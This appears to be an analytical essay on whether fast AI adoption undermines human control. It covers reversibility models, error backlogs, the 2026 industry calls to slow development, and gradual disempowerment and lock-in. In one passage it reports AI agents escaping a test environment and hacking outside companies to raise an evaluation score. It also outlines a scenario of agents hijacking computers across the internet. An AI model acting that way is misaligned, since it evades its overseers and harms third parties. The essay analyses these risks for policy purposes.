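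If adoption is irreversible, the planner can't later undo what was adopted in the first period. With the same numbers, the best initial rate of adoption is two thirds when the risk is 20 per cent, slightly under a half when it is 26 per cent, and zero when it is 40 per cent. A planner who couldn't learn would adopt fully at 20 per cent and not at all at 26. Irreversibility therefore makes an optimistic planner adopt more slowly, but the chance to learn still gives a mildly pessimistic one a reason to begin with partial adoption.

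Gans compares this with "lab learning", where people discover harms over time without adopting anything. Lab learning has no effect on how much to adopt at first if adoption is reversible, but if adoption is irreversible, an optimist should wait for results. Gans doubts that a lab can reveal everything, since AI changes how people behave. A new social media algorithm may look harmless in a short test but have broader effects once millions of people have adjusted to it.

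Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that learning takes only time. In their model, many sectors choose between an old technology and a new one whose productivity grows faster. The new one may lead to a disaster, which then arrives at random at a rate *λ*, regardless of how many sectors have adopted it. Every year without a disaster makes people more confident that there won't be one. If it does strike, a sector that uses the new technology is unable to switch back with probability *η*. A sector should adopt once

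gain today > μ × λ × η × (discounted loss if stuck)

where *μ* is again the current probability that the technology is harmful. If *η* were zero, the right-hand side would be zero too, and each sector should adopt as soon as the new technology was more productive. All the caution in the model comes from the possibility of getting stuck.

Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this with an initial disaster risk of 20 per cent, an average wait of 20 years for a disaster if one is coming, and a 50 per cent chance, *η*, that a sector gets stuck. If the new technology grows by 2.6 per cent a year, compared with 2 per cent for the old one, full adoption should take about 40 years. If it grows by 3.8 per cent, adoption should take almost 60 years, because the potential damage grows along with the technology's capabilities. Lowering *η* to 5 per cent in the same equation would cut the 60 years to about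 24. The exact durations mean little, but they depend heavily on *η*, which nobody has measured.

The published version, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), limits the result about faster technologies to cases where the social damage is large. In the earlier version, Acemoglu and Lensman explain that they separated learning from adoption mostly for simplicity, and acknowledge that early adoption could speed up learning or increase the risk.

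*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a firm deciding how far to scale up a technology. People learn about the technology's dangers both as it scales up and over time. Some side effects show up only after a technology has been widely used for a while. The firm can stop scaling up but can't scale down. It also gains more from success, or suffers less from failure, than society does.

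Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend an adaptive speed limit, a cap on scale that a regulator raises as reassuring news arrives. For example, it might allow a million users this year and five million next year if nothing has gone wrong, but keep the limit at a million if something has. They prove that such a cap gives the best guaranteed result when the regulator doesn't know what the firm has learned privately or how willing it is to take risks. If even a firm with little to lose chooses to stay below the cap, society has no reason to want it to expand faster. Among policies with this guarantee, the adaptive cap is also the only one the regulator would have no reason to abandon later, provided the number of possible scales is finite.

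The proof doesn't determine how high the cap should be. To set it, a regulator would have to know what society would gain, lose and be likely to learn at each scale. The case for the cap also depends on irreversibility. If firms could scale down cheaply, learning alone would be a much weaker reason for a cap.

| Model | How people learn about harm | Can they scale back? | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
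| Gans | By use | Yes | Adopt fully unless the risk is high |
| Gans | By use | No | Adopt partly at intermediate risks |
| Acemoglu and Lensman | By waiting | Not in every sector | Adopt over decades |
| Koh and Sanguanmoo | By use and by waiting | No | Raise a cap as news arrives |

The relaxed view depends on both favourable assumptions, that people learn things from using AI that they couldn't learn by waiting, and that they can withdraw afterwards. If they can learn this way but can't withdraw, the argument supports small trials. If they can withdraw but would learn just as much by waiting, they can still adopt what already looks worthwhile, but they have no reason to adopt anything just to learn about it.

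### Resilience in place of foresight

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a broader case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which took decades to transform economies because organisations had to change how they worked. For catastrophic risks, they recommend *resilience*, which means preparing in advance to limit the damage when harm occurs. They oppose attempts to keep powerful AI in a few hands. If many applications depend on a few models, a flaw in one model can affect many users at once.

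Resilience reduces the harm from a late reaction. If the city can limit its possible loss to 15 million, even irreversible adoption is worth 10 million, compared with 6 million for waiting. Whether the city can withdraw then matters much less. Gans notes that when adoption is reversible, reducing the potential damage also reduces the value of learning about it through early use.

Narayanan and Kapoor may disagree with Acemoglu and Lensman about speed less than it seems. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread over decades, and Acemoglu and Lensman think it should. They differ on whether this will happen by itself. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, private firms adopt AI too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. If the model is right, resilience will have to develop faster than Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

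Some forms of resilience also can't be added late. Gans suggests protecting historical records against AI forgery by giving genuine documents a timestamp that nobody can alter. A timestamp from 2040 can't prove that a photograph existed in 2020, so an archive would have to start timestamping before the forgeries spread. People who plan to correct mistakes after adoption may therefore still have to prepare beforehand.

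### Telling beforehand what will be reversible

Acting first where mistakes are reversible requires some idea of which mistakes can be reversed. Neither Gans nor Acemoglu and Lensman model why a technology becomes difficult to abandon. They assume that planners know whether they will be able to switch back, or the probability that they will.

If the stakes are low, adoption can be the better choice even when the city is very unsure that it could withdraw quickly. Let *r* be the probability that it will be able to withdraw at once when bad news arrives. Adoption is then worth 4 + 12r, which is more than waiting is worth if *r* is above about 17 per cent. With a possible loss of 300 million, *r* has to be above 92 per cent. Whether effects can be reversed therefore matters most for grave harms, which are often the ones people have the least experience of reversing.

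Collingridge's signs of inflexibility are useful because people can check most of them before they build anything. But he found them in large engineering projects. A school can subscribe to a chatbot with little capital and no long lead time, and can cancel within days, so by his signs the chatbot looks very flexible. Yet Acemoglu and Lensman use language models in secondary schools as their example of a technology that may be impossible to roll back even after it has clearly harmed learning. A school can block a chatbot in an afternoon, but its pupils can still use it at home and may have stopped practising writing without it.

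*Social Control of Technological Risks* identifies three types of risk that are especially hard to manage: those with newly discovered causes, those that depend strongly on social and political responses, and those that come from broad, loosely defined capabilities. The risks of general-purpose AI seem to fit at least the last two types. Past success in controlling exhaust fumes is therefore weaker evidence that mistakes with AI can be corrected after adoption than it might appear, because chemists could predict what a pollutant would do before it became widespread.

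Reversibility can also be partial or change over time. In the OECD chapter's example, a new forest may grow on land cleared for farming and look like the old one, but have different ecological features. Gans says a technology can become harder to replace as it develops. By the time its harms emerge, the alternatives may have received so little investment that nobody can switch to them. He suggests funding several kinds of AI system even if one dominates the market, which is close to Collingridge's advice to keep options open.

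People can probably recognise some irreversible effects in advance, such as deaths, published secrets and large sunk costs, but they are less likely to foresee dependence that builds up through habit. One response is to sort uses by how much damage they could do, which may be easier to judge than reversibility. Acemoglu and Lensman propose a "regulatory sandbox", where low-damage sectors can adopt freely and high-damage sectors must wait until a set date. In their model, some version of this is always better than leaving adoption entirely to firms that bear only part of the damage.

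### What delay makes permanent

Waiting can cause irreversible harm even when it seems like the cautious choice. Suppose the city's numbers stand for lives and the new technology is a medical treatment. It would save ten people in the first year. In the second, it would save another ten or, because of a hidden defect, kill thirty. If the treatment is irreversible, waiting still has the higher expected value, 6 lives compared with 4. But ten people whom the treatment would have saved die in the first year, and approving it later can't undo that. A rule against irreversible choices can't settle the matter, since both choices are irreversible for someone. A judge ruling on an interim order has a similar problem when either side could suffer a loss that money can't repair.

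In the OECD chapter, climate policy is a case where acting early and waiting can both have irreversible consequences. If governments act early, they may spend money they can't recover on a problem that turns out to be smaller than they feared. If they wait for better science, some of the warming in the meantime may be permanent.

Some models imply that delaying a technology loses little of its value. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a single household lives forever and discounts the future at 4 per cent a year. If the new technology grows at 3.8 per cent, most of its total value lies far in the future, so postponing it by a year loses only about 0.2 per cent of that value. This is a reasonable way to count income that the same people will receive a little later, but a poor way to count patients who die before a treatment arrives, because the later benefits go to other people.

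Coal power shows how large such losses can be. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, pollution from coal-fired power stations killed an estimated 23,600 people in the United States in 2004. Stricter controls had reduced this to 13,200 a year by 2010. The article gives an expected total of roughly 4,000 deaths from the Chernobyl disaster, less than a third of the deaths from American coal in 2010. Deaths from pollution are as irreversible as deaths from an accident, and a country that burned coal because it feared a nuclear accident may have caused more deaths than it prevented.

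These deaths count against waiting when a new technology would prevent them, and against late correction when the technology causes them. How long the effects last also matters. Suppose the treatment's later effects last five years instead of one. Waiting for the news now saves 30 lives in expectation, and it still forgoes ten lives because the delay is still one year. The expected number of lives saved by irreversible adoption falls from 4 to −20, because a bad result would kill thirty people every year. If the treatment can be withdrawn as soon as bad news arrives, adoption saves 40 lives in expectation, so being unable to withdraw it now means 60 fewer lives saved, up from 12.

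## The view that speed removes control even when each step can be undone

The city that considered buying its supplies through AI agents had one decision to make, one piece of news to wait for and one withdrawal to carry out. In other cases, agents may make thousands of changes a day, and keep making them while people are still dealing with the previous day's. Critics of the relaxed view think people can then lose overall control even if they could undo each change. They point to harm done before people respond, growing backlogs, later actions that depend on earlier ones, and decisions that are always out of date.

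### Right in the end, wrong most of the time

Suppose AI agents keep a city's housing benefit records. One of them wrongly stops a tenant's payments, and three months later a clerk restores them and pays the arrears. The tenant has all the money owed, but spent three months short of rent and may have borrowed at a high rate to cover it. Someone who thinks only irreversible effects threaten control can accept this, because they never denied that delay does harm.

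The argument is stronger when errors recur. If a record stays correct for an average of *M* months before the next error, and each correction takes *R* months, the record is wrong for this share of the time:

R / (M + R)

With *R* at 3 months and *M* at 12, the share is a fifth. If busier agents bring *M* down to one month, the share rises to three quarters, even though the clerks work as quickly as before and fully correct every error. Tenants want correct payments, and a long series of complete repairs doesn't give them that. At some point it becomes odd to say that the city still controls its records and that doing so is just very burdensome.

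### Errors that arrive faster than repairs

Suppose the agents across the whole city make 1,000 errors a day and the clerks can repair 800. The backlog grows by 200 a day and reaches 73,000 after a year. If the city then stops the agents, the clerks clear the backlog in about 91 days, so the city gets its records back after a very bad year.

The wait also grows, however. If the clerks take cases in order, an error made on day *t* has 200*t* others ahead of it and waits *t*/4 days. The wait is three months after a year and a full year after four, even though the clerks work as fast as before. This matters when a correction has a deadline, because an error that was reversible when an agent made it can become irreversible in the queue. If landlords can evict tenants after 60 days without rent, then from day 240 the clerks reach every new case too late. They could do better by skipping cases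 already past the deadline, but they would still miss the deadline on 200 cases a day.

Unrepaired errors may also cause new ones. A bank's agent, for example, may see a stopped payment and mark the tenant as a bad risk. Leave the eviction deadline aside, and suppose each unrepaired error causes 0.01 new ones a day. The backlog *B* then changes at a daily rate of

dB/dt = 1,000 − 800 + 0.01 B

and if it starts at zero, after *t* days it is

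B = 20,000 (e^(0.01 t) − 1)

When the city stops its own agents, they no longer add 1,000 errors a day, but other organisations' agents keep acting on the wrong records. The clerks can then reduce the backlog, *B*, only if 0.01 *B* is less than 800, so *B* must be below 80,000. If the city's agents are left running, the backlog passes that figure after about 161 days. The threshold is the same as in the supplier register, with a steady inflow of errors added.

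| City stops its agents on day | Backlog without follow-on errors | Days to clear | Backlog with follow-on errors | Days to clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20,000 | 25 | 34,400 | 56 |
| 150 | 30,000 | 38 | 69,600 | 204 |
| 160 | 32,000 | 40 | 79,100 | 444 |
| 170 | 34,000 | 43 | 89,500 | never |

On day 170, a clerk can still correct any single record in a few minutes, but this does not mean the clerks can correct all of them.

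Speed matters here only relative to the speed of repair. If the city doubled both, to 2,000 errors and 1,600 repairs a day, an error made on day *t* would still wait *t*/4 days for repair in the version without follow-on errors. If it doubled only the errors, perhaps because a person had to approve every repair, the wait would be six times as long. The backlog is therefore a reason not to automate actions faster than corrections, and a city that automated both equally could largely avoid it.

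### Undoing what others have built on

Faster repair helps less when other people have built on the mistake. Suppose the city's agents also allocate its flats, and they give one to the wrong family. The next day, the city can reverse this by moving one family back. But the agents then give that family's old flat to a second family, and the second family's flat to a third. If one more family moves each month, a city that reacts after three months has to move about four families back. If faster agents move one more family each day, the same three-month delay means moving about 90.

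None of these families did anything wrong, and each has a fair claim to stay. Any of them could move again, so every step is reversible by itself. More clerks wouldn't solve the problem, because each repair harms somebody. The database row that Waghmare and Sufi lost was a small example of the same problem.

The city could instead leave the chain alone and give the wronged family the next suitable flat, as most cities probably would. This works well as long as flats are much alike and another one comes free soon, but it works badly for things that exist only once, such as the licence to run the city's only airport.

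### Decisions about last year's situation

People can also fall behind when nobody has made an error. Suppose a legislature decides wisely and can repeal anything it passes, but always takes a year to study a development, debate it and act. Its laws fit if conditions change little in a year. But if conditions change completely every six months, each law deals with conditions that have changed twice since the study began. A replacement would be just as late, so the citizens' choices, though real, never address the conditions they currently live in.

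Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, describes the problem with a character from *The Lord of the Rings* in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Treebeard, a wise and ponderous tree, needs a full day to say hello to another tree, so the hobbits struggle to rouse him before an army cuts down his forest. Amodei thinks political institutions stand in roughly this relation to AI. (A felled forest is hard to restore, so the image combines slowness with irreversibility.)

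METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is a milder example. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, assessed the models Anthropic had on 15 July and published its review on 5 November, 113 days later. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed their early warning threshold. By November, Anthropic had finished training at least two newer models, according to the dates in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* An early warning is much less useful if it arrives after two more models have been trained.

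The best answer to this argument is that people can set rules in advance and don't have to decide case by case. A rule that no agent may stop a tenant's payments without a person's approval applies even to agents that nobody had imagined when the city adopted it. Being out of date is therefore a serious problem mainly when conditions change in kind, so that the rules no longer cover what matters. AI may well change conditions in this way, but speed alone doesn't guarantee it.

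### The calls to slow AI development in 2026

In 2026, people inside the AI companies began to argue publicly that development was too fast. On 28 July, employees of the leading companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". A day later, thezvi counted 1,224 signatories in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* and noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the statement. The signatories feared that AI would soon automate AI research and that progress might then accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems".

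Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the workers asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They wrote that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the means to slow everyone together. As with the valley's households, a company can pause its own training but not the whole field's.

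The statement came a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies to improve their score on an evaluation. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said afterwards that the industry might have to pace development to give society time to "harden around some of these new capability levels".

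Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further in September and wrote that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because early models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. With current models, he believed, even "an extra year or two" spent on safety research could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps:

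- Every leading company gives outside evaluators permanent access much like an employee's. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law requires it.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Most of this case would hold even if speed were not harmful in itself. Amodei's main example of what could go wrong is a swarm of agents that takes over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers, which he feared could become possible within 6 to 12 months. Someone who believes that only irreversible or self-entrenching effects threaten control has good reason to fear this too. Amodei comes closer to treating speed itself as the threat when he writes that society needs more time for public deliberation, as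 does Altman when he speaks of time to harden. The 2026 calls are therefore good evidence that informed people think AI is moving too fast, but much weaker evidence that they would think so if every step could be undone.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the field as a whole. It still rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable. The evaluators would help people notice problems sooner, and the speed limits would give them more time to do so. Under the main speed limit, a company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop a successor. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times) reports that Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait for itself and said it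 might extend it. METR took 11 weeks to assess how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. An embedded evaluator could be faster, but 14 days looks short for any outside judgement that the company is supposed to act on.

Anthropic also delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Amodei said this had let the company move staff to security work, and that they had found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. This resembles the city's clerks catching up, although extra repair capacity helped as much as a smaller inflow. The number is Anthropic's own, and it is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the issues were and how many remain.

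On the same day, Altman and Greg Brockman made a different proposal in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, calling for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’* quotes their reason, which is that even perfectly aligned AI may be beyond control if it is vastly beyond human understanding. This worry is about the size of the gap between AI and people, so it would apply even if the gap took a century to open. Slower progress helps only if people use the time to understand more. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that the proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

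Critics object to Amodei's plan for different reasons. In Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI says the waiting periods are too short and nothing in the plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI argues that Anthropic's lobbying has pushed in the opposite direction. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want a law to ban superintelligent AI permanently and pause advanced development until federal rules exist. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi says evaluators have so far had less access than the companies promised. The Indian Express notes that Donald Trump and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, disagreed with the call to slow down.

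### Faster models and later laws

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that since October 2025, Anthropic's models had improved on an index of benchmarks 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. In one year, the company had made progress that would have taken about two years at the earlier rate. METR tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80 per cent of the acceleration.

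The figure is less certain than the interval implies. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. Most of the tasks have clear answers, unlike much real work. METR also cautions, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), that progress from 2023 to 2025, the basis for comparison, may have been unusually slow. Outsiders can't settle these doubts, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defends the redactions partly by arguing that the details could help others go faster. If he is right, publishing the evidence would help the public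 react sooner but would also shorten the time it has to react.

The EU has meanwhile delayed some of its AI rules. The AI Act's duties for high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, were to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending law that took effect on 27 July, six days before that date, postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, a 2026 article in The National Law Review. If the pace that METR measured held for those 16 months, they would bring as much progress as about 30 months at the old rate, or 18 to 46 months using METR's lowest and highest estimates.

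This comparison shows that the gap can widen from both ends, but it doesn't show that Europe has lost control of anything. A benchmark index doesn't count the new problems a regulator faces. The postponement was also a choice, so it is a poor measure of how quickly the EU could act in an emergency. A duty that applies to screening job applicants may fit the models of 2027 as well as those of 2026, for the same reason that a standing rule can outlast the agents it was written for.

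### Whether the claim is true by definition

Those who claim that late reactions matter mainly where effects are irreversible or self-entrenching have a good reply to much of this. A backlog of more than 80,000 with follow-on errors is self-entrenching. Few cities would bear the cost of moving 90 families, so that chain isn't reversible either. Once a landlord has evicted a tenant, it is too late to correct the error. In these cases speed did damage by making the effects irreversible, so irreversibility is still the threat to control.

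This reply risks making the claim true by definition. If every loss of control counts as some kind of irreversibility, nobody can learn anything about AI from the claim.

The charge seems unfair for follow-on errors and chains of dependence, because the city could measure the rate of those errors, the length of the chains and the cost of moving a family without first knowing whether it had lost control. But the defender has to concede that it isn't enough to ask whether people can undo an agent's action on the day it happens. The defender must also ask whether people could undo all the accumulated actions on the day they are likely to react, and a developer who certifies each action as reversible hasn't answered that question.

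The plain backlog of 73,000 errors, with no deadlines and no follow-on errors, is harder for the defender. It clears in 91 days once the agents stop, so it is reversible and doesn't entrench itself. But if the city can't stop the agents, because tenants need their payments and nobody else can make them, the backlog grows for as long as the agents run. The defender could call this irreversible, but "irreversible" would then mean little more than "out of control", and the charge would be correct. The defender could instead insist that the city is still in control because it could stop the agents if it really wanted to, but that is a factual claim about the city and may be false.

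Control also needs a time limit. Without one, a city that would get its records right in 30 years would count as controlling them today. A version of the claim that could be false might therefore go like this:

- Before anyone knows the outcome, people set a time limit and a cost limit for restoring it.
- They sort AI-mediated processes into two groups, according to whether they could restore the accumulated effects within those limits if new ones stopped on the day they are likely to react.
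- They count control as lost if principals agree on a different outcome and fail to get it within the time limit.
- The prediction is that when principals react late, most losses of control will occur among the processes whose effects they could not have restored.

If the limit is 180 days, a city that stops its agents after a year and clears the plain backlog in 91 days fits the prediction. A city that tries to stop its agents and can't is a counterexample, because its records could still be restored. One such city would refute the claim that *only* irreversible effects endanger control. The weaker claim, that *mainly* irreversible effects do, would be false only if such cases were as common as those in which irreversible effects endanger control, and nobody has counted them.

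AI development itself may be such a case. If "Pacing the Frontier" is right that nobody has the tools to slow the whole field, people could lose control of its pace even if they could reverse the effects of every model released so far.

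## The view that lost leverage cannot be won back

People who have no tools for slowing AI today can still demand them, because governments need their taxes, companies need their work and politicians need their votes. The fourth view is that if those needs disappeared, people would lose the leverage they use to correct everything else and would have little left to win it back with. Kulveit and colleagues call this *gradual disempowerment*. They don't assume that any AI system seeks power, or that AI improves suddenly.

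### Institutions that need people

Governments, markets and cultures serve people tolerably well, partly because people vote, strike and boycott. Kulveit and colleagues think it matters at least as much that these institutions can't run without people, though this is easy to overlook because nobody has seen an exception.

A government that lives on income taxes has a reason to educate its citizens, and even a dictator needs guards who could refuse an order. Companies make what people want because people have money, and most people have money because companies need their work. In the United States, labour's share of GDP has stayed near 60 per cent for over a century. Culture depends on people too. Ideologies that ruined their followers have usually faded because they had nobody else to spread them.

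With AI, states, companies and ideologies could stop depending on people. A state could raise most of its revenue from AI companies, which Kulveit and colleagues compare to oil states' reduced need for their citizens' taxes. It could also police its streets with machines that never refuse orders. Companies could sell mainly to each other, and a harmful ideology could keep spreading among AI systems. People might still vote, but a government would lose less by ignoring them.

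How much leverage people keep depends largely on how completely AI replaces human work. If AI took over only nine tenths of it, some of the remaining workers might gain leverage. For example, a few hundred indispensable grid engineers could stop an automated economy by going on strike. But only the engineers would have that leverage, and everyone else would depend on their generosity.

### How one loss weakens the other repairs

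When one institution stops serving people, they usually turn to another. Voters ask the state to restrain companies, for example. Kulveit and colleagues reply that companies can also influence the state and voters, as when tobacco companies used their money to shape policy and public opinion for decades.

A repair can also turn an economic problem into a political one. Suppose people lose their wages to AI, and the state taxes AI companies to pay everyone an income. This solves the economic problem for as long as the state keeps paying. But the state no longer relies on taxing people's wages, which weakens their political control over it just when they need that control to keep the payments going.

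Each step in such a process may be reversible. Suppose 50 haulage firms replace their drivers with AI. Any of them could rehire its drivers, but its costs would rise and it would lose customers to the other 49. All 50 could go back together if a law required it. The drivers could once have pressed for such a law by threatening a strike that would have emptied the shops. Now they have no work to withhold, and the firms can spend part of their savings on lobbying against the law. Kulveit and colleagues call the loss of influence "effectively irreversible" in roughly the sense that a return is physically possible, but the people who want it can no longer bring it about.

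The process may take decades and still outrun the response, for several reasons:

- The early signs may be good. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues plot, wages rise at first as AI takes over more tasks, then collapse before it has taken over all of them.
- People may grow richer while their influence shrinks. Growth would look healthy even if more and more of it served purposes that nobody had chosen.
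- The human alternative may decay in advance. If students expect AI to take over translation, fewer of them will learn to translate, and companies will find it harder to return to human translators.
- People may expect the change to affect somebody else. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, cites a 2023 survey in which 62 per cent of respondents expected AI to have a major impact on the workforce within 20 years, but only 28 per cent expected it to affect their own job.

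The first and last of these lengthen reaction time, while the decay of skills shortens the correction window, as the shrinking repair team did for the supplier register. Kulveit and colleagues think people can still intervene today, but write that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process.

### Why a promise is not enough

Governments could promise people a share of the new wealth before their labour loses its value. Carvalho, an economist at Oxford, doubts that such promises would last. He argues that elites have no incentive to support a basic income once production and military strength no longer depend on the population. He presents this as an unlikely but catastrophic outcome.

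The economist Daron Acemoglu gives the general reason in *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?* (2002). Private contracts work because the state enforces them, but nobody stands above the state to enforce its own promises. Paying rulers to give up power doesn't solve the problem, since citizens can't bind themselves to keep paying people who no longer rule. A ruler may keep promises to protect a reputation, but this works only if citizens can punish a breach later, which requires the same leverage that they are losing.

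Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, use this idea to explain why nineteenth-century elites gave poorer people the vote. In their model, the poor can threaten a revolution only in some years. The elite pays them off in those years and stops when the threat passes. Suppose the payment is worth 10 a year, a successful revolution would be worth 60 to the poor, and they value money at 90 per cent as much for each year they have to wait. If the threat returns in any later year with probability *q*, an offer made under threat is worth

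10 + 90q

With *q* at 0.2, the offer is worth 28, so the poor would rather revolt. Payments guaranteed every year would be worth 100. The vote secures such payments, because a poor majority can then set taxes itself. If *q* is above about 0.56, the elite can keep power and still satisfy the poor, since it will have to pay in most years anyway. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that this may explain why Germany, which had the most developed socialist party of the time, created a welfare state. They acknowledge other causes of wider voting rights, such as changing values and rivalry within the elite, but consider the threat of revolution the main one in Britain, France, Germany and Sweden.

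In the model, a rare threat of revolution can win people the vote because they can carry it out now. The model also implies that if automated security forces made revolution hopeless in every year, the elite would have no reason to pay people or share power with them. People who expect their leverage to fade should therefore ask for lasting rights while they still have it, even if they are offered a generous payment.

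A right differs from a payment because, as Acemoglu and Robinson (2006) explain, political institutions also regulate who will hold power in future. But their 2000 model assumes that nobody can take the vote away. They acknowledge that coups happen, but reply that people are hard to exclude once they have formed parties. Gradual disempowerment could make excluding them easier.

People also cannot count on the losses from bad institutions to bring about reform. In its background to the economics prize that Acemoglu and Robinson shared, the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024) notes that harmful institutions often persist because nobody believes the elite's promises to reform them.

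### A transfer that lasts 3.2 years

In a hypothetical example, a state owes its citizens a yearly transfer that costs it 10. It pays only while breaking the promise would cost it more. At first, people can answer a missed payment with strikes, unpaid taxes and lost votes that would cost the state 30. As AI takes over their work, this leverage halves every two years. After *t* years it is worth

30 × 2^(−t/2)

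which falls to 10 after about 3.2 years.

People get a warning only if they track their leverage, because the state keeps paying the full 10 while that leverage falls by two thirds, and then stops. By the first missed payment, people can no longer punish the state enough to make it pay, and if they need another year to organise, their leverage will be down to about 7.

Doubling the initial leverage or halving the transfer to 5 would each protect the transfer for only two more years. If leverage halved every four years instead of two, the transfer would last 6.3 years. These figures all assume that people can punish each missed payment separately. If they could punish the state only once, however many payments it missed, it would do better to default immediately, because waiting a year would mean paying another 10 to reduce the punishment by less than 9.

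People can do better by turning their leverage into a right that others will enforce. Suppose that in the first year they secure a court that can reliably take 12 from the state for every missed transfer. The state then keeps paying even after strikes have become useless.

However, the court needs someone to enforce its rulings. If it relies on automated police under the government's command, its power may fade too. A court whose maximum penalty starts at 20 and halves every eight years protects the transfer for eight years. The right lasts longest if its enforcers have their own means of pressuring the state and their own reasons to use them.

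### Lock-in through advanced AI

In gradual disempowerment, people can lose power without anybody planning to keep it from them. *Lock-in* means that an arrangement is very likely to persist for a long time because leaving it is hard or someone actively prevents it. Either can occur without the other. Disempowered people might regain leverage if an automated economy broke down and needed humans to repair it, but a locked-in regime might have prepared for this. A society could also lock in democracy, and its citizens would then keep their power.

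Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that advanced AI would make extremely stable institutions possible. They assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. They think AGI would allow an institution to pursue fixed goals for millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

Finnveden and colleagues start from the reasons past regimes ended: foreign armies invaded, rulers died, new technologies favoured new values, or soldiers joined a rebellion. A world government would have no foreign enemies, AI systems don't age, and automated forces loyal to the regime wouldn't join a coup. It is unclear how much each change would matter. They cite one author who considers succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China, and another whose analysis indicates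 that the average dictator would have ruled only four years longer without ageing.

An institution would also have to keep its goals from drifting. It could store copies of the original AI system in many places and restart one to judge any doubtful case. Several systems could also vote. If each misjudges 1 case in 100, independently of the others, a majority of three is wrong about once in 3,400 cases and a majority of five about once in 100,000. Voting protects against random errors but not against a flaw that all the systems share.

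Finnveden and colleagues claim less than these time spans might suggest:

- They argue that such institutions are feasible, and say little about whether anyone will build them. Almost nobody may want an institution whose goals its founders could never change.
- Their claim about millions of years assumes that most of the world's economic and military powers agree to set up the institution and let it defend itself.
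- They are less certain that developers can give AI the intended goals and keep those goals stable than that an institution could store its goals or defend itself.
- They don't consider stability bad in itself. It could preserve basic rights, or fix everything except what people decide by voting.

Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, which summarises a later paper, adds mechanisms such as people living indefinitely or modifying themselves so that their beliefs can't change. Its author isn't very confident that these will happen, but thinks they are likely enough to be worth preparing for.

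Finnveden and colleagues also suggest, speculatively, that AI could solve commitment problems. Groups that distrust each other could jointly design and empower an AI system to enforce their compromise. Citizens would then have the outside enforcer that Acemoglu finds missing from politics, and their transfer could continue after they lost their leverage. But the state would have to accept this enforcer, and would have little reason to once citizens could no longer punish it for refusing. Whether AI made the transfer to citizens or their exclusion permanent could therefore depend on how early they bargained.

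### Sahoo's capacity threshold

An arrangement can also become hard to leave through neglect. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, describes governments that chase visible crises, leave more and more decisions to AI, and lose the expertise to challenge its recommendations. Below a critical level, rebuilding that expertise would cost more than any institution is willing to spend while AI is doing the work. In simplified notation, human capacity *C* changes from year to year as follows:

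C(next year) = C × (1 − δD − α)

*D* is the share of decisions that officials delegate to AI. The baseline values are 0.08 for *δ*, the loss from delegation, and 0.09 for *α*, the loss from disuse. If officials delegate every decision and capacity goes unused, it falls by 17 per cent a year and halves in under four years. Sahoo puts the point of no return at 15 to 20 years in the baseline case, and at 8 to 50 years with other values.

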